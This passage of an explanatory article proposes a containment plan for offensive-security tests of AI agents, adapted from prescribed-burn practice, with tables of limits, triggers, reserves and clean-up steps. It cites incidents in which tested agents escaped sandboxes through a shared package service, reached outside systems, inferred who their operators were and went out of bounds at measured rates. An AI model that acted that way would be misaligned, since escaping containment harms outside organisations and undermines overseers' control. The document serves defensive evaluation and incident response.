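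The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a brief on incident reporting and response in May, before the July incidents. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop that same week, defines incident reporting as formally notifying a designated government body and information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Neither definition covers phoning a company whose systems an agent has entered, though the October guidance has a separate practice for coordinating with affected parties.

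Britain isn't imposing rules either. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes shared practices that could later inform formal standards, and states that it isn't meant to mandate requirements. For now, Anthropic's practices probably have the most force, because evaluators that want access to its unreleased models have a reason to accept them.

### An invented test

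Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could take over a company's network. Its staff build a simulated company with 40 machines and write 50 tasks, from guessing a weak password to controlling the whole network. The model will attempt each task ten times with its classifiers switched off, for a total of 500 runs. All the figures in the plan are illustrative.

The plan gives five jobs to named people:

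- The approver, a senior manager who is not responsible for the model's release date, signs the plan.
- The test lead runs the test, as a burn boss runs a burn.
- Two watchers are on duty at all times.
- A reviewer from outside the testing team checks the plan beforehand and the clean-up afterwards.
- An incident owner deals with outsiders if something escapes.

In the tables below, "fire" marks an item from burn planning, "AI" marks one from the AI guidance or a developer's published measures, and "new" marks a proposal that goes beyond both. The approver, test lead and reviewer roles come from fire practice, but keeping the approver away from the release date is new.

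### Permitted conditions

| Condition | Limit | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version named in the approval | New |
| Assumed ability | Solves no more than one of the ten hardest tasks in the pilot | New |
| Network | No connection beyond the simulated company | AI |
| Software packages | A separate copy for each run, on machines that staff use once | AI |
| Length of a run | 12 hours, and the agent may give up at any time | New |
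| Size of a batch | 120 runs | New |
| Approval period | Thursday 08:00 to Monday 08:00 | Fire |

Separate copies of the software packages give agents no common service to attack or leave notes on. This precaution would have seemed unnecessary before July. OpenAI used its shared package service partly to keep agents from contacting public sites directly, but the agents got out through it. With separate copies, though, agents can't install anything the team did not foresee.

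The approval lapses if the team trains the model further, gives it new tools or removes another safeguard. It also lapses if the team raises the 12-hour limit, because AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when they are allowed more computing power.

The approver may reuse the plan for a newer model after a short check only if the model does no better than the old one on a fixed set of offline hacking tasks and goes out of bounds no more often in simulation. If it does better on the tasks, the old approval is void, and the team has to reconsider every limit and run a new pilot. The simulation requirement is there because a model can become more prone to breaking limits as well as more capable of it, as AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra showed.

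### The pilot

On Thursday the team makes 20 of the 500 runs, two on each of the ten hardest tasks. It adds four runs on two tasks that staff have made impossible. Crews learn most from a test fire when they light it in representative fuel, and the equivalent for an AI agent is a task on which it is likely to get stuck. The team runs this pilot inside a second sandbox, as Anthropic recommends for escape attempts. Using impossible tasks on purpose is a new proposal.

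Staff read all 24 transcripts, partly to find out what the agents learned about their surroundings. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite precautions.

If a model went out of bounds as often as Claude Mythos 5 did at AISI, all 20 pilot runs would be clean only about 1 percent of the time. At GPT-5.6 Sol's lower rate, that would happen 56 percent of the time. After 20 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent, which would mean about 67 bad runs among the remaining 480. So the pilot can reveal a badly built test or a model that often goes out of bounds, but a clean result doesn't justify relaxing any other part of the plan.

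### The go/no-go list

The test lead completes this list on Friday afternoon. Each answer needs written evidence, and a "no" or a blank forbids the test.

| Question | Evidence | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is this the approved version of the model? | Matching digital fingerprint | New |
| 2. Is everything else as it was when the approver signed? | Dated list of changes, each with approval | Fire |
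| 3. Do all attempts to reach outside from the agent's own machine fail? | Result for each route | AI |
| 4. Did the model fail to break out when staff told it to try? | Transcript of the attempt | AI |
| 5. Has someone solved every task in this environment in the past week? | Date of each solution | AI |
| 6. Does the prompt state the scope as instructions? | Signature of a reader who did not write it | AI |
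| 7. Are all the fictional names and addresses free of real owners? | Search results | New |
| 8. Did the monitor catch a planted violation today? | Seconds from action to alert | New |
| 9. Did the stop switch end every run in a rehearsal today? | Seconds taken | AI |
| 10. Are the watchers and reserves available, with no other test to cover? | Names and answered calls | Fire |

The fifth question is stricter than Anthropic's version and takes the most work, but it is worth the effort because faulty tasks are common. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, misconfigurations and loopholes. At that rate, at least five of the 50 tasks would have a fault. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed environments as false positives, which is one reason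 to ask for evidence instead of a ticked box.

After completing the list, the test lead phones the approver, as Forest Service burn bosses now do. The runs start at 18:00 on Friday in four batches of 120. The test lead uses the two-hour gaps between batches to repeat questions 3, 8 and 10 and read any alerts. If every batch runs for its full 12 hours, the test ends at midnight on Sunday.

The test may end sooner than planned. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. If two batches give that precision on most tasks, the test lead can cancel many of the remaining runs, which leaves fewer chances for an escape.

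### Reserves

| Reserve | Response time | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that can block a command | Before the command runs | AI |
| Switch that stops every run | 2 minutes | AI |
| Second network barrier, built on different software | Always on; isolates the whole environment within 5 minutes | AI |
| Security engineer on call for this test alone | On the phone in 5 minutes, working in 15 | Fire |
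| Night contacts at hosting companies and software registries | First call within an hour of an escape | New |

This plan counts response times for people and switches from the moment the monitor raises an alert, because the Bandelier plan's four hours had no clear starting point. The eighth go/no-go question covers the delay before the alert.

The switch has to be fast because 120 agents, each issuing a command every 12 seconds, would issue 1,200 in two minutes.

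### Triggers

The NWCG template has a detailed form for each trigger point, but a shorter version is enough here:

| Condition | Action | Who decides | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The barrier blocks an agent's attempt to leave the simulated company | End that run | Software | AI |
| Five such attempts in one batch | Pause the batch and read the transcripts | Either watcher | New |
| Agents in separate runs exchange information | Pause every run | Either watcher | AI |
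| An alert remains unexplained for 15 minutes | Pause every run | Software | AI |
| The monitor or the outside logs stop working | Pause every run | Software | Fire |
| An agent reaches any system outside the simulated company | End every run, isolate the environment and call the incident owner | Either watcher, without asking | Fire |

An alert counts as explained only if the reported activity did not happen or was within scope. The 15-minute limit is half of what OpenAI allows, which seems feasible for a test that one team is watching all weekend.

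The limit of five attempts is a compromise. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in the AISI test, a batch of 120 would average between three and four attempts, and about one batch in four would reach five. At Mythos 5's rate, a batch would average 25, and the watchers would pause almost at once. Both rates come from a test with open internet access, so the team should revise the limit after the pilot.

Ending runs also affects the score. If the agents that get stopped are the ones most willing to try unusual routes, the model will look weaker than it is. The team should report those runs as incomplete, not as failures.

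Either watcher may pause the test, but only the approver and the reviewer together may restart it. NIST, NSA and CISA want evaluators to verify and strengthen containment before they resume. The plan also requires the test lead to explain in writing how and why the agents did what they did. OpenAI closed a hole in early July without explaining why the agents involved had acted as they did.

### Search and clean-up

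In the week after the last run, the team:

- compares the network logs, which the agents could not alter, with the list of permitted connections;
- scans all the transcripts with a model other than the one under test, after hiding 20 invented violations among them;
- reads at least 100 transcripts, starting with every run that raised an alert and then those on tasks that no agent solved;
- cancels every credential, keeps a copy of any affected machine and destroys the rest.

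If the scan misses more than one of the 20 planted violations, staff improve the scan and run it again. Reading long transcripts is slow, and AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely. The reviewer then signs that the test is out. The reviewer's signature is adapted from fire practice, the log checks and short-lived credentials follow AI guidance, and the planted violations are new.

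The developer keeps the transcripts for at least two years and searches them again whenever anyone discloses a new kind of escape. Until the reviewer signs, the results are provisional and nobody may use them to approve a release.

### The incident owner

The incident owner is an executive with a deputy, and the plan gives both names and phone numbers. Burn plans also list in advance whom to notify. What the owner must do is partly new:

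- Phone an affected organisation as soon as staff identify it, and within 24 hours at most, even if nobody yet knows how the agent got in.
- Notify the authorities and publish an account.
- Pay the victim's direct costs, with authority to spend the first $1 million without asking anyone.

The owner also runs a public contact point for companies that find an unknown party's agent in their systems. The US agencies recommend such a channel, and it might have reduced the number of days in July that OpenAI and Hugging Face spent investigating the same intrusion separately.

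If a contractor built the simulated company, the developer's incident owner still makes the calls and pays first.

### Replaying three incidents

| Incident | What would probably have stopped it | What would not have | Cost in time and realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Separate software packages for each run; failing that, a pause after the alert of 27 June | Testing outside connections, because the agents used an unknown flaw | Much more setup for tens of thousands of agents; no unplanned downloads |
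| Anthropic, from January | Testing outside connections before each batch | Solving the tasks beforehand, in the case of the agent that broke its own target | A few minutes per batch; no loss of realism, since Anthropic meant the tests to be offline |
| AISI, July | The closed network | Testing outside connections, because AISI had allowed them on purpose | Time to copy tools into the sandbox; no contact with live services or real people |

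Anyone can make a plan fit three incidents that have already happened, so it is fairer to ask what a careful planner would have written in June 2026.

That question casts the least doubt on the result for Anthropic. Its staff already believed the tests were offline, and checking a belief like that is ordinary practice. A planner might not have thought to look up the fictional company's name, but the shared name would have done no harm if the connection had been closed.

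The plan's effect in the AISI case is less certain. Open access was common practice, so an approver in June might well have signed an exception for it. The plan would have helped only if it had required the approver to justify that exception for Mythos 5 in particular.

OpenAI's case is the hardest. In June, a planner would probably have kept the shared package service, regarding it as a safeguard. The plan would then have depended on its triggers, and on responders accepting on 27 June that activity from a hacking test could still be outside the test's scope. The plan also covers only tests, while OpenAI's trouble began in training runs.

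If solving a task or reading a transcript takes an hour, the plan will take 282 hours of staff time, or about seven working weeks for one person, not counting the time to build the barriers. The team will spend 50 hours on the tasks, 24 on the pilot, 108 on watching and 100 on reading afterwards. The runs last from Thursday to midnight on Sunday, and final results come a week later. Irregular's usual turnaround is two to three days, so a developer that adopted the plan would have to start testing earlier or release later.
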